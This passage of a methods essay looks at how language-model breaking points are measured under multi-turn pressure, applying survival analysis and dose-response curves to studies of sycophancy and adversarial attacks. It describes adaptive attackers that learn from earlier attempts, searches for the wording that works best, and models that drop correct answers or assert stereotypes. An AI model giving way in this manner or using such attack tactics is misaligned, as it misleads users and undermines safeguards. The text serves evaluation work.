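The order clearly reversed only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Grok 4.2, the two were tied in one test and social pressure was more effective in the other. The other three models kept the same order in both tests. Stating the wrong answer without appealing to authority or other people was the most effective pressure overall in both settings.

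The effect of answering first also differed between models. Averaged over the five kinds of pressure, the rate of giving in fell from 36.9% in the single-turn test to 10.8% in the multi-turn test for Grok 4.2, but rose from 40.1% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No single correction factor could convert single-turn thresholds into multi-turn ones for both models.

### Attackers who learn from a model with no memory

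A model's breaking point can depend on earlier attempts even if the model has no memory of them, because the attacker can remember them. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Adversaries* with 21 scenarios in which a model had to protect a secret or resist a planted instruction, among other tasks. An attacking model could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while the defending model received every attempt in a fresh session. Three leading models played both roles, in 945 runs of up to 15 rounds.

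| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the ICML conference gives slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

These figures don't show that the attackers learned anything. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, 14% of runs would succeed within 15 rounds, not far from Gemini's result. The researchers therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts per run but only some of them their history. Attackers with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs (36%), and those without it succeeded in none of 36. Adaptation alone accounted for the difference on these scenarios.

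With only 36 runs, the true rate without history could be as high as about 8%, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The strength of a fifteen-attempt attack therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker reads the replies.

In another control on three scenarios, defenders benefited from seeing earlier attempts. Attackers succeeded in 57% of runs against defenders that started afresh each time and in 31% against defenders that could see the earlier rounds. The rate fell to 15% when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. History therefore does not always favour the attacker, although most models in Cisco's tests failed more often in conversations than on single prompts.

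### Averaging over paths

A tester can answer most of these problems by fixing the path. If every model receives the same script, the threshold has a definite meaning for that script. If the tester draws the order at random for each run, the threshold belongs to a definite average,

*p̄*(*d*) = (1/*K*) Σ *p*ₖ(*d*),

where *pₖ*(*d*) is the failure probability at dose *d* on path *k*, and *K* is the number of possible paths. Twelve messages can come in about 479 million orders, but the tester doesn't need to try them all. A few hundred random orders give a good estimate of the average, just as a poll of a thousand people can describe a country.

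Averaging over paths is enough to make the breaking point well defined, but the average may not describe any single path. Suppose a model has a threshold of 4 on half of the paths and 8 on the other half, with the same slope of 1.1 on each. The averaged curve crosses 50% at level 6, where the model fails 90% of the time on half of the paths and 10% on the rest. The average takes from level 4 to level 8 to rise from 26% to 74%, so the model appears to break more gradually than it does on any path.

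In Jordan's results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini have almost identical average compliance rates when the three histories are weighted equally (35% and 36%), but GPT-5 mini is much more compliant when asked directly, and Opus 5 is more compliant after the larger request. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a survey experiment about affordable housing, the main measure changed with question order, and Qwen matched the human result on it only when the researchers pooled the two orders.

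An average over random orders suits ordinary users, whose conversations take many different paths, if those orders resemble the ones in real conversations. It is less useful against an attacker, who can look for the path where the model is weakest. A few hundred random orders could easily miss that path.

Fixed scripts have a similar weakness. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in 20-turn conversations with 50 simulated mental health patients. Some patients followed a planned path, and others adapted each message to the model's last reply. The models overstepped their role about equally often in both versions, but the first breach came at turn 4.6 on average with the adaptive patients and at turn 9.2 with the planned path. A fixed script can therefore make a model's breaking point appear about twice as late as it is with an adaptive user.

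A script can also bias a comparison against the model it came from. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful runs without adapting them. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the original defender and 12% against the other defenders. A developer who tests a new model with attacks that broke the old one should therefore expect a much lower failure rate, even if the new model is no harder to break.

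If a service accepts only one message per conversation, there is no history, so a threshold can be stated without specifying earlier messages. For longer conversations, a tester can report results for a few named histories alongside the average. Jordan recommends that refusal benchmarks add such histories and compare each one with the same request asked directly. Using three histories triples the number of runs, a modest amount of extra work given that one harmless question lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 30% to almost zero.

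## The turn at which a conversation fails

A tester who keeps pushing until the model fails usually reports the turn on which it failed, such as turn 6. This is a time-to-event measurement, like the number of months until a patient relapses. Medical statisticians use survival analysis for such data because some patients have not relapsed when the study ends. Testers face the same problem, since they have to stop at some turn and many conversations have not failed by then.

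### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let *T* be the turn of the first failure. The survival function is the probability that a conversation gets past turn *t* without failing:

S(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*).

The hazard is the chance of failing at turn *t* for a conversation that has not failed before it:

h(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*).

A conversation survives past turn *t* only if it survives every turn up to then, so

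S(*t*) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(*t*)).

In a conversation, the hazard can change with each message, whereas it stays the same across independent attempts at one request. For example, if the hazard is 20% at turn 1, 10% at turn 2 and 5% at turn 3, 68% of conversations get past turn 3.

A conversation that is still holding at the last turn is a censored result, since *T* is known only to be larger. Some conversations also end early for other reasons. Suppose a tester starts 20 conversations and four fail at turn 1. A server fault then cuts off four others. None of the remaining 12 fails at turn 2, and three fail at turn 3. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each turn's hazard from the conversations still running at that turn, which gives

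S(3) = 16/20 × 12/12 × 9/12 = 60%.

Counting the four interrupted conversations as successes would give 65%, and leaving them out would give 56%.

The method assumes that interrupted conversations had the same risk of failing as those that continued. This is probably true when a server fault ends the conversation, but probably not when a rule ends it because the attacker has given up, since attackers are most likely to give up when the model is resisting well.

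### Why the average turn misleads

The simplest summary is the average turn of first failure among the conversations that failed. This average ignores every conversation that didn't fail. PropensityBench's "resilience" score has this flaw.

To include conversations that did not fail in an average, testers must assign them a turn of failure. The true value is unknown and may be infinite, so testers usually substitute the last turn of the test. The result is a restricted mean, the average number of turns before failure or the end of the test, whichever comes first. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in reverse. It adds up the share of requests already broken after each of ten attack plans, so a higher score means earlier failure.

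SYCON Bench, a test of sycophancy with five turns per conversation, uses a measure called Turn of Flip. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) defines it as the mean of the earliest turn at which the model departs from the expected position. The paper gives no rule for conversations that never flip, but its scores suggest that they count as five. Some models score below 1, so the score must be the number of turns held before the flip. A conversation that flips can therefore score at most 4, and o3-mini's average of 4.97 over 100 debates would be impossible if conversations that never flip did not score higher.

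Turn of Flip is therefore a restricted mean, and it has two weaknesses. A score of 2.5 could come from a model that flips immediately in half of its conversations and never in the rest, or from one that always flips after two or three turns. The score is also capped at five. Three models scored between 4.85 and 4.90 in the debates, close to o3-mini's score, and the test can't show how they would compare over a longer conversation.

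*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer test. A language model plays a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. Half of the 200 opening questions contain a false factual assumption, and the other half assume a stereotype. A conversation "collapses" when the tested model asserts the false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. If a conversation never collapses, its collapse turn is defined as infinity, but the average uses the last turn instead.

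The table shows the results for the stereotype questions. The last column, worked out from the published averages, covers only the conversations that collapsed.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Mean turn, test stopped at 5 | Mean turn, test stopped at 25 | Mean turn, collapses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% | 4.2 | 13.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% | 4.5 | 15.2 | 7 |
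| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% | 4.9 | 21.5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% | 5.0 | 22.6 | 13 |

Claude Sonnet 5's average turn rises from 4.9 to 21.5 on the same conversations only because the test runs longer. Most of its conversations never collapsed, so the average mainly reflects where the tester stopped. Averaging only the conversations that collapsed ignores how often a model collapses. That average puts Claude Sonnet 5 about one turn ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek collapsed more than twice as often.

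GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed on these questions in the first five turns, but it had collapsed in a fifth of conversations by turn 25. A five-turn test would have recorded 100 censored results, meaning that each conversation ended before any collapse was observed. Tang and colleagues reasonably conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy.

The median is less sensitive to the test's length. Once half of the conversations have failed, running the test longer cannot change the median. On the stereotype questions, the median collapse turn was between 6 and 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 16 and 20 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two models had no median within 25 turns.

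A median time to failure is easy to misreport when few runs fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested agents that chose at each of 20 steps between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one at the end. The paper reports a median time to failure of 17 steps, but 82.4% of runs never failed, so 17 cannot be the median over all runs.

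### What counts as a failure, and who is pushing

Survival analysis assumes that testers know what event they are timing. SYCON Bench counts any departure from the expected position as a flip. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested this scoring on 55 conversations in which the user supplied valid new evidence and the model should have changed its position. The scoring counted 25 of them as flips.

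SPINE has a related problem at the first turn. If the model's first reply does not state the correct position, SPINE counts the conversation as a collapse at turn 1, before any pressure. This hardly affects the commercial models, but it accounts for 37 of the 100 factual conversations with Olmo3-7b-Instruct, a small open model. Of all 100 conversations, 57% had collapsed by turn 5, compared with 32% of the 63 that began correctly.

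A judge's false alarms add up over turns just as they do over repeated attempts. At a rate of 2% per reply, they would wrongly end about 40% of 25-turn conversations. In SPINE, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of 100 sampled turns. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge, so its own results need particular caution.

The turn at which a model collapses also depends on the simulated user. On the factual questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with the full method, but in only 20% with the fixed scripts from SYCON Bench. Tang and colleagues also tried a weaker model as the user, and a strong model limited to four tactics. The weaker model caused more collapses by turn 5 (46% against 33%), but the limited one caused more by turn 25 (81% against 75%), so which of these two tests is harsher depends on how many turns the tester runs.

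### Risk from turn to turn

SPINE reports cumulative collapse rates, as PropensityBench does, so the hazard shows more clearly how the risk changes. The next table gives the percentage of remaining conversations on factual questions that collapsed in each block of five turns, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
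| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 86 | 43 | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 52 | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 34 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 27 | 15 | 11 | 17 |

Two models with the same share of collapsed conversations by turn 5 can collapse at different rates afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same share at that point, but over the next five turns Gemini collapsed in 42 of its remaining 49 conversations and DeepSeek in 26 of its remaining 50. Gemini's figures after turn 10 are weak evidence because they rest on seven conversations or fewer.

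After turn 10, the risk is lower for all four models. This drop can appear even if the risk within each conversation stays constant, so it does not by itself show that a model becomes more resistant after resisting for ten turns.

### Nine models and eight rounds of pushback

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the most detailed survival analysis of how models respond to pushback. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. The benchmark had 700 questions in 39 academic subjects, with up to eight follow-up messages challenging the model's answer. The analysis included only conversations that began with a correct answer, and the event was the first turn at which the model abandoned that answer. Conversations in which the model kept its answer for all eight turns were censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

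The features tested as predictors of failure include the subject, the model and "drift", which measures how much the meaning of the text changes. A program converts each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings have similar lists. Prompt-to-prompt drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive user messages, and cumulative drift is the running total.

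Li and colleagues compared three families of statistical model:

- **Cox proportional hazards models** let the underlying risk follow any pattern over the turns. Each feature then multiplies that risk by a factor that stays the same at every turn. If an abrupt message triples the risk at turn 2, it must also triple it at turn 7.
- **Accelerated failure time models** assume that features stretch or compress the time to failure. A factor of 0.5 means that failure comes in half as many turns. The researcher also has to choose a general shape for the distribution of failure times.
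- **Random survival forests** build many decision trees, each of which sorts conversations into groups with different survival curves, and average the results. They assume no particular shape.

The researchers fitted these models to 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They evaluated the risk rankings by concordance, the share of comparable pairs in which the conversation with the higher predicted risk failed first. Random guessing scores 0.5. They evaluated the predicted probabilities by the integrated Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where zero is perfect.

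| Statistical model | Concordance | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, basic | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with separate drift effects for each model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Accelerated failure time (Weibull) | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

Li and colleagues partly attribute the Cox models' poor Brier scores to the failed assumption that prompt-to-prompt drift has the same effect at every turn (*p* = 0.032 in the basic model and 0.021 in the other). A single figure for how much an abrupt message raises the risk of failure is therefore an average over turns at which the effect differs.

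That failure is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for every conversation at every turn would score 0.25, which is better than the Cox models' 0.34. A Cox model can match the average failure rate at each turn, so it should score no worse than 0.25 even if its assumption about drift is wrong. The Cox models' concordance was also nearly as good as the winning model's. An error in how the researchers calculated the probabilities seems more likely.

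Some results from the accelerated failure time models are too good. One version had a Brier score of 0.000 at turn 8, which would require almost perfect predictions of which conversations would hold. These models used drift totals for the whole conversation, which can keep growing only while the conversation survives, so the features may have revealed the outcome. The concordance of 0.874 therefore doesn't show how accurate a forecast would be during a live conversation.

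The same concern applies to a warning system the researchers built from one of these models. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of conversations that failed and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that did not. The result covers 140 conversations, although a fifth of the full data would be more than 900.

### Does drift protect a model?

Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between messages sharply raised the risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the Cox model estimated that such a change multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift appeared to lower the risk, and the accelerated failure time model associated it with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as a conversation drifts, and they argue that the agreement between the two methods rules out a statistical artefact.

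Selection is a simpler explanation. Suppose half of 1,000 conversations are fragile, with a 30% chance of failing at each turn, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance.

| Turn | Fragile conversations left | Sturdy conversations left | Overall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 16% |
| 3 | 245 | 480 | 11% |
| 5 | 120 | 461 | 8% |
| 8 | 41 | 434 | 4% |

The overall hazard falls by almost three quarters, yet no conversation becomes safer. The fragile ones fail early and leave the sturdy ones behind.

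Selection can also make past drift look protective at a single turn. Suppose half of the conversations are fragile, failing 60% of the time after an abrupt message and 10% of the time after a gentle one, while the other half are sturdy and never fail. Half of each kind receive an abrupt message and half a gentle one, and then every surviving conversation receives a gentle message. Fragile conversations make up 29% of those that survived the abrupt message and 47% of those that survived the gentle one, so 2.9% of the first group and 4.7% of the second fail on the next message. The earlier abrupt message appears to cut the risk by 40%, although it had no effect on the conversations that survived it.

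This could produce the pattern in the Cox model, and totals that grow with survival could produce the same pattern in the other method. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift survived a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones, which is the opposite pattern.

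Other pooled data show how strong such patterns can be. In the reward experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step, but the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step after that. The 84,540 runs combined eight models and 64 sets of conditions, some much more prone to early failure than others, so the pooled hazard should fall steeply even if no agent became less likely to fail as its run went on.

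Selection of this kind can make the hazard fall but cannot make it rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hazard in SPINE rose from about 15% per turn in turns 2 to 5 to 32% in turns 6 to 10, so the increase needs another explanation, such as accumulating pressure or better arguments from the simulated user.

Three kinds of data would help to separate selection from adaptation:

- **Restarts.** The tester takes the questions that survived four turns and asks them again in new conversations. In the example above, selection predicts a hazard of about 8% at the new first turn, because these are mostly sturdy questions. If the models had adapted during the conversation, the hazard should return to about 16%.
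- **Assigned histories.** The tester writes transcripts in which the model has already held its position for several turns, some with high drift and some with low, and assigns them at random to all questions. No question has dropped out, so a lower failure rate after high drift would be evidence of adaptation.
- **Repeated runs of each question.** The tester compares hazards only between runs of the same question on the same model. Talokar and colleagues do something similar when they compare attack languages, by giving each harmful request its own underlying hazard. Easy requests then can't distort the comparison.

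Restarts work only if fragility comes from the question and the model. If it comes from a chance word in an early reply, a new conversation would remove it, and the result would look like adaptation.

### A pilot with fifteen conversations

The studies above mostly concern wrong answers and stereotypes. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small pilot on harmful requests, in which an attacking model made five requests to each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each of the 15 conversations had up to ten rounds. Four failed, three in round 1 and one in round 2.

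Four of the 15 conversations failed, at a reported average round of 1.25. The average number of rounds completed across all 15 is 7.67, counting ten for each of the 11 that did not fail.

With four failures in 15 conversations, the 95% interval for the overall failure rate runs from about 8% to 55%. Claude failed twice and the other models once each, which is too few failures to rank the models. Gemini also faced fewer attacks, because the attacking model refused to write three of them. None of the 11 conversations that got past round 2 failed later, but a true late failure rate of up to about 24% is compatible with that result.

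The pilot gives some evidence against a constant hazard. If every conversation had the same risk of failure in every round, the chance of all four failures coming in the first two rounds would be about 3 in 1,000. This calculation treats the conversations as independent, but they are not quite independent because two of the failures involved the same request. A mixture of easy and hard requests would be enough to explain the pattern.

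Three models judged every reply on a five-point scale. According to the conference version, *ADVERSA* by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, pairs of judges gave the same score 41% to 60% of the time. This disagreement matters less for timing failures, because most of it was about whether a refusal was hard or soft, and neither counts as a failure. All three judges agreed on each of the four failures.

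In the conversations where the target model never failed, scores varied in the early rounds and then settled into refusal. All 11 lasted the full ten rounds, so the change cannot come from fragile conversations ending early. The models may have become more resistant, as Owiredu-Ashley suggests. But in earlier, longer runs, the attacking model had lost track of its goal and started thanking its target, so the pressure may have weakened.

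Failures also do not come early in every test. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the sycophantic failures their judge cited came after the first reply. Their simulated users followed a plan that built up pressure over five messages, and the judge cited the worst failure, not the first. A model can fail in round 1 if an attacker makes the full request at the start, but not if a user reveals the difficult part later.

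## Comparing the summaries on the same results

Testers can report quite different breaking points for the same model without making mistakes, because they summarize its failures differently. The differences are easiest to see in a worked example where the true failure probabilities are known.

Suppose a tester puts two models through pressure levels 1 to 12. Both have logistic failure curves that start near zero and reach 50% at level 6. The "gradual" model has a slope of 0.5 and the "abrupt" model has a slope of 2. With slope *b*, the failure probability at level *x* is

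p(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*x* − 6))).

At level 2, the gradual model fails with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and the abrupt model with probability 1/(1 + e⁸), or 0.03%. The order reverses above level 6, and at level 8 the gradual model fails 73% of the time and the abrupt model 98%.

### One climb up the ladder

The tester starts at level 1, opens a fresh conversation at each level and stops at the first failure. The chance of getting past a level is the product of the chances of surviving that level and each one before it. For the gradual model at level 4, that is 0.924 × 0.881 × 0.818 × 0.731 = 0.487, so 51% of climbs end at or before level 4. The table gives the percentages for both models.

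| Level | Gradual: fails at this level | Gradual: broken by this level | Abrupt: fails at this level | Abrupt: broken by this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 33.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 51.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 37.8 | 69.7 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 84.9 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| 7 | 62.2 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 94.9 |

The median first failure is level 4 for the gradual model and level 6 for the abrupt one, although both have the same midpoint. The gradual model tends to fail earlier because it has a real chance of failing at every level, and those chances accumulate as the level rises.

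A single climb can also be far from the median. The gradual model breaks at level 1 in 8% of climbs and gets past level 7 in 6%. If the tester climbs once with each model, the gradual model breaks first 74% of the time, the abrupt model breaks first 13% of the time, and the rest are ties.

Now suppose the tester halves the step size and starts at level 0.5. The gradual model's chance of getting past level 3 becomes

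0.940 × 0.924 × 0.905 × 0.881 × 0.852 × 0.818 = 0.482,

so its median first failure drops from level 4 to level 3. The next table repeats the calculation for other step sizes, with each climb starting one step above zero.

| Step size | Median first failure, gradual | Median first failure, abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 5.5 |

A tester who used steps of two would call the models equally robust, while one who used quarter steps would report that the abrupt model withstands almost three times as much pressure. A single observed break therefore depends on the slope of the curve and the spacing of the test steps, as well as the midpoint. Toxicologists have the same problem with the highest dose that shows no significant harm. ChemSafetyPro's *What Is Benchmark Dose (BMD) and How to Calculate BMDL* lists that measure's heavy dependence on the choice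 of doses as a limitation, and notes that the benchmark dose depends less on dose spacing.

Testers who climb the ladder many times can avoid this problem by recording passes as well as failures. Because every level starts a fresh conversation, the share of climbs reaching a level that fail there estimates the failure probability at that level. In 50 climbs with the gradual model, about 41 would reach level 3 and about 7 of those would fail there, which is close to the true 18%. The 50 climbs would take about 220 runs, but estimates at high pressure would be poor because only about three climbs would get past level 7. The method also doesn't work if the tester raises the pressure within one conversation, because earlier messages may then affect the result.

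### Five ways to summarize the runs

Suppose the tester instead makes 20 fresh runs at each of the 12 levels, or 240 per model, and fits a logistic curve. If the results match the true probabilities, the summaries are as follows, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

| Summary | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Median first failure, steps of one | 4 | 6 |
| Midpoint | 6.0 (5.3 to 6.7) | 6.0 (5.7 to 6.3) |
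| 5% level | 0.1 (below 0 to 1.7) | 4.5 (3.9 to 5.1) |
| Average failure rate, levels 1 to 12 | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average failure rate, levels 1 to 6 | 25% | 7% |
| Average failure rate, levels 6 to 12 | 79% | 94% |

The midpoint doesn't depend on the step size, and its interval shows how precisely the tester has measured it. But the midpoint is the same for two models that behave very differently under mild pressure. Sehwag and colleagues found that real models also differ in how quickly failures rise with pressure.

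A midpoint can mislead further if the tester defines it relative to each model's starting performance. Nicholson did this for programs that recognize pedestrians, setting the threshold at the distortion that halved a program's accuracy. One program looked very robust only because its accuracy was low to begin with. By the same rule, a language model that fails 40% of the time without pressure would count as broken only when it failed 70% of the time. Nicholson recommends reporting the starting accuracy and the threshold together.

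The 5% level separates the two models clearly. It comes from inverting the curve:

*x*(5%) = 6 − 2.94/*b*.

The gradual model reaches a 5% failure rate at level 0.1, which is below the lowest level tested. It already fails 7.6% of the time at level 1, so the tester has no data at the 5% level and relies entirely on the formula. Both models reach a 10% failure rate within the tested range, the gradual one at level 1.6 and the abrupt one at level 4.9. EFSA (2023) gives a similar reason for using 10% with chemicals that damage DNA and cause cancer. A 10% increase is the lowest that most studies can detect, and estimating it normally requires little or no extrapolation beyond the data.

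The area under the curve, divided by the width of the range, is the average failure rate. For levels 1 to 12 it is

(1/11*b*) × [log(1 + exp(6*b*)) − log(1 + exp(−5*b*))].

This gives almost the same result for both models, with the gradual one slightly ahead. The abrupt model looks more than three times as safe if the test stops at level 6, but the gradual model looks safer if the test starts there. Nicholson avoided the area because a distortion such as blur has no natural maximum, so the experimenter has to choose where to stop.

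The area is more useful when the tester weights the levels by how often they occur, because the unweighted area treats every level as equally common, which is rarely true. If 90% of a service's conversations are at level 2 and 10% at level 8, the gradual model fails in 18% of all conversations and the abrupt model in 10%.

The area under a curve can also show differences that a threshold does not. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the area under the risk-compute curve to calculate an "average efficiency", which they report as risk per unit of computation. For the SFT version of Tulu 3, C@0.5 was infinite under both the gradient-based attack and iterative refinement, but the average efficiency of refinement was seven times as high. Most of that gap reflects the difference in computation per step, because the success rates after ten steps were much closer, at 42% and 31%. An attacker who pays for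 computation would want the efficiency figure, while a developer studying refusals would learn more from the success rates.

The next table compares the five summaries.

| Summary | What it keeps | What it hides | What it assumes | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observed break | A real failure that people can inspect | Slope, step size and luck | That one climb is typical | Proving that a failure is possible; none of the decisions below |
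| Midpoint with interval | The dose at which half of runs fail, and its precision | Failures under mild pressure | That failure rises with dose and passes 50% | Ranking models whose curves do not cross |
| 5% level with lower bound | The dose at which failures stop being rare | Behaviour at higher doses | The shape of the curve's lower end, unless tested there | Bounding fairly rare harm |
| Full curve with the raw counts | The failure rate at each dose | Differences between requests and wordings | The chosen formula, between and beyond the tested levels | Setting an attempt limit at a given dose |
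| Area under the curve | The average failure rate over a range | Where in the range the failures occur | That the range and weights match real use | Ranking models for a known mix of pressure |

The full curve is the least misleading summary, provided the tester publishes the number of runs and failures at each level. Readers can work out the other summaries from it, except the outcome of a particular climb. If only one number can be reported, the pressure level at which the model has a low failure rate, given with its lower bound, is usually better for safety than the midpoint, since few developers would release a model that fails half the time under realistic pressure.

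The choice has practical consequences. Suppose a developer wants to limit users to *N* attempts at level 2 and keep the chance of any failure below 5%. With a failure probability of *p* per attempt, the limit is

*N* = log(0.95) / log(1 − *p*), rounded down.

The developer could allow 152 attempts with the abrupt model but none with the gradual model, where a single attempt already has a 12% chance of failure. The midpoint of 6 does not show this difference.

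### The case against curves

The first objection is that measuring a curve takes many runs. A curve from 240 runs covers one model, one request and one kind of attack. Repeating it for 100 requests and three attacks takes 72,000 runs. Testers can reduce the number of runs by choosing levels adaptively or pooling requests, but a pooled curve describes an average request.

The limit of 152 attempts shows a more serious problem. It depends on a failure rate of 0.03% at level 2, and almost all the apparent precision of that figure comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Twenty runs at that level cannot confirm it. If none fails, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, and the tester would need about 9,000 runs without a failure to rule out rates above 0.03%.

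Suppose an odd phrase in the test makes the abrupt model fail an extra 1% of the time at every level. The tester would still have a better than even chance of seeing no failures in the 60 runs at levels 1 to 3, and the fitted curve would look excellent, but the safe limit would be four attempts instead of 152.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has run into these problems with its "time horizon", the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its researchers fit a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, so the time horizon is the same kind of midpoint as a 50% breaking point. In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

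METR's researchers also warn that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated horizon for 80% success. They estimate that measuring a horizon for 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths, and scoring errors far below 1%. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Judges of harmful replies err well above that rate, so a claimed 1% breaking point deserves the same suspicion.

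In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which moved its midpoint toward longer tasks. In a pressure test, a few failures at very low pressure could distort the midpoint in a similar way. Including a baseline failure rate in the formula reduces this risk, and METR tried the equivalent by capping the success rate at 99.5%.

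The midpoint can also conflict with the results closest to it. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had succeeded on none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

Across the reasonable alternatives that METR tried for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% estimate varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% estimate by a factor of two. The formula that best predicted results on new groups of tasks gave every model the same slope, which suggests that separate slopes added more noise than information. Copying that choice in safety testing is risky because the gradual and abrupt models differ only in slope, so a shared slope would make them look identical. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source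 of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

A curve can fit averages well even when results vary a lot between prompts. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how often a model uses a word it has been told to avoid. It measured pressure as the probability that the model would have used the word without the instruction. A curve fitted to the averages of five groups of prompts had an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. For single replies, a related measure of fit was 0.165. This contrast overstates the problem, because the two measures aren't directly comparable and even a perfect curve can't predict the result of a single randomly sampled reply. Still, the paper reports that pressure left much of the variation between prompts unexplained.

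That variation helps attackers, who can look for the wording that works best. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models with 12 new wordings of the same kind of pressure, six from each of two writers. On average, the new wordings made the models give way 13 to 29 percentage points less often than the original script did, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual wordings ranged from 22 points less effective than the original to 8 points more effective, so the best wording beat the average of the 12 by about 21 points. These results cover only 23 to 37 questions per model, but they are enough to show that "level 6" means little without the exact message.

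An attacker who can apply any level of pressure also has no reason to start at the lower levels. At level 12 the gradual model fails 95% of the time and the abrupt one almost always, so one or two attempts are enough against either. The lower part of the curve matters for ordinary users and for attackers who must keep the pressure mild to avoid a filter. For other attackers, a developer needs to know the failure rate under the strongest attack that testers can find, though a stronger one may exist.

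### What published guidance asks for

In 2026, several government bodies published advice on reporting test results, though none of it was written for breaking points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft for comment in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against drawing conclusions that go beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure.

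A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommends that testers state whether their interval covers performance on the exact questions in a benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

Suppose a tester sends 50 requests to a model at level 6, 20 times each. Half of the requests always fail and the other half never do, so the failure rate is 50%. More runs of the same requests would give the same rate. But the tester has only 50 independent pieces of evidence about similar requests in general, so the 95% interval for their failure rate runs from about 36% to 64%. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give 47% to 53%, which is too wide for the 50 requests tested and much too narrow for similar requests in general.

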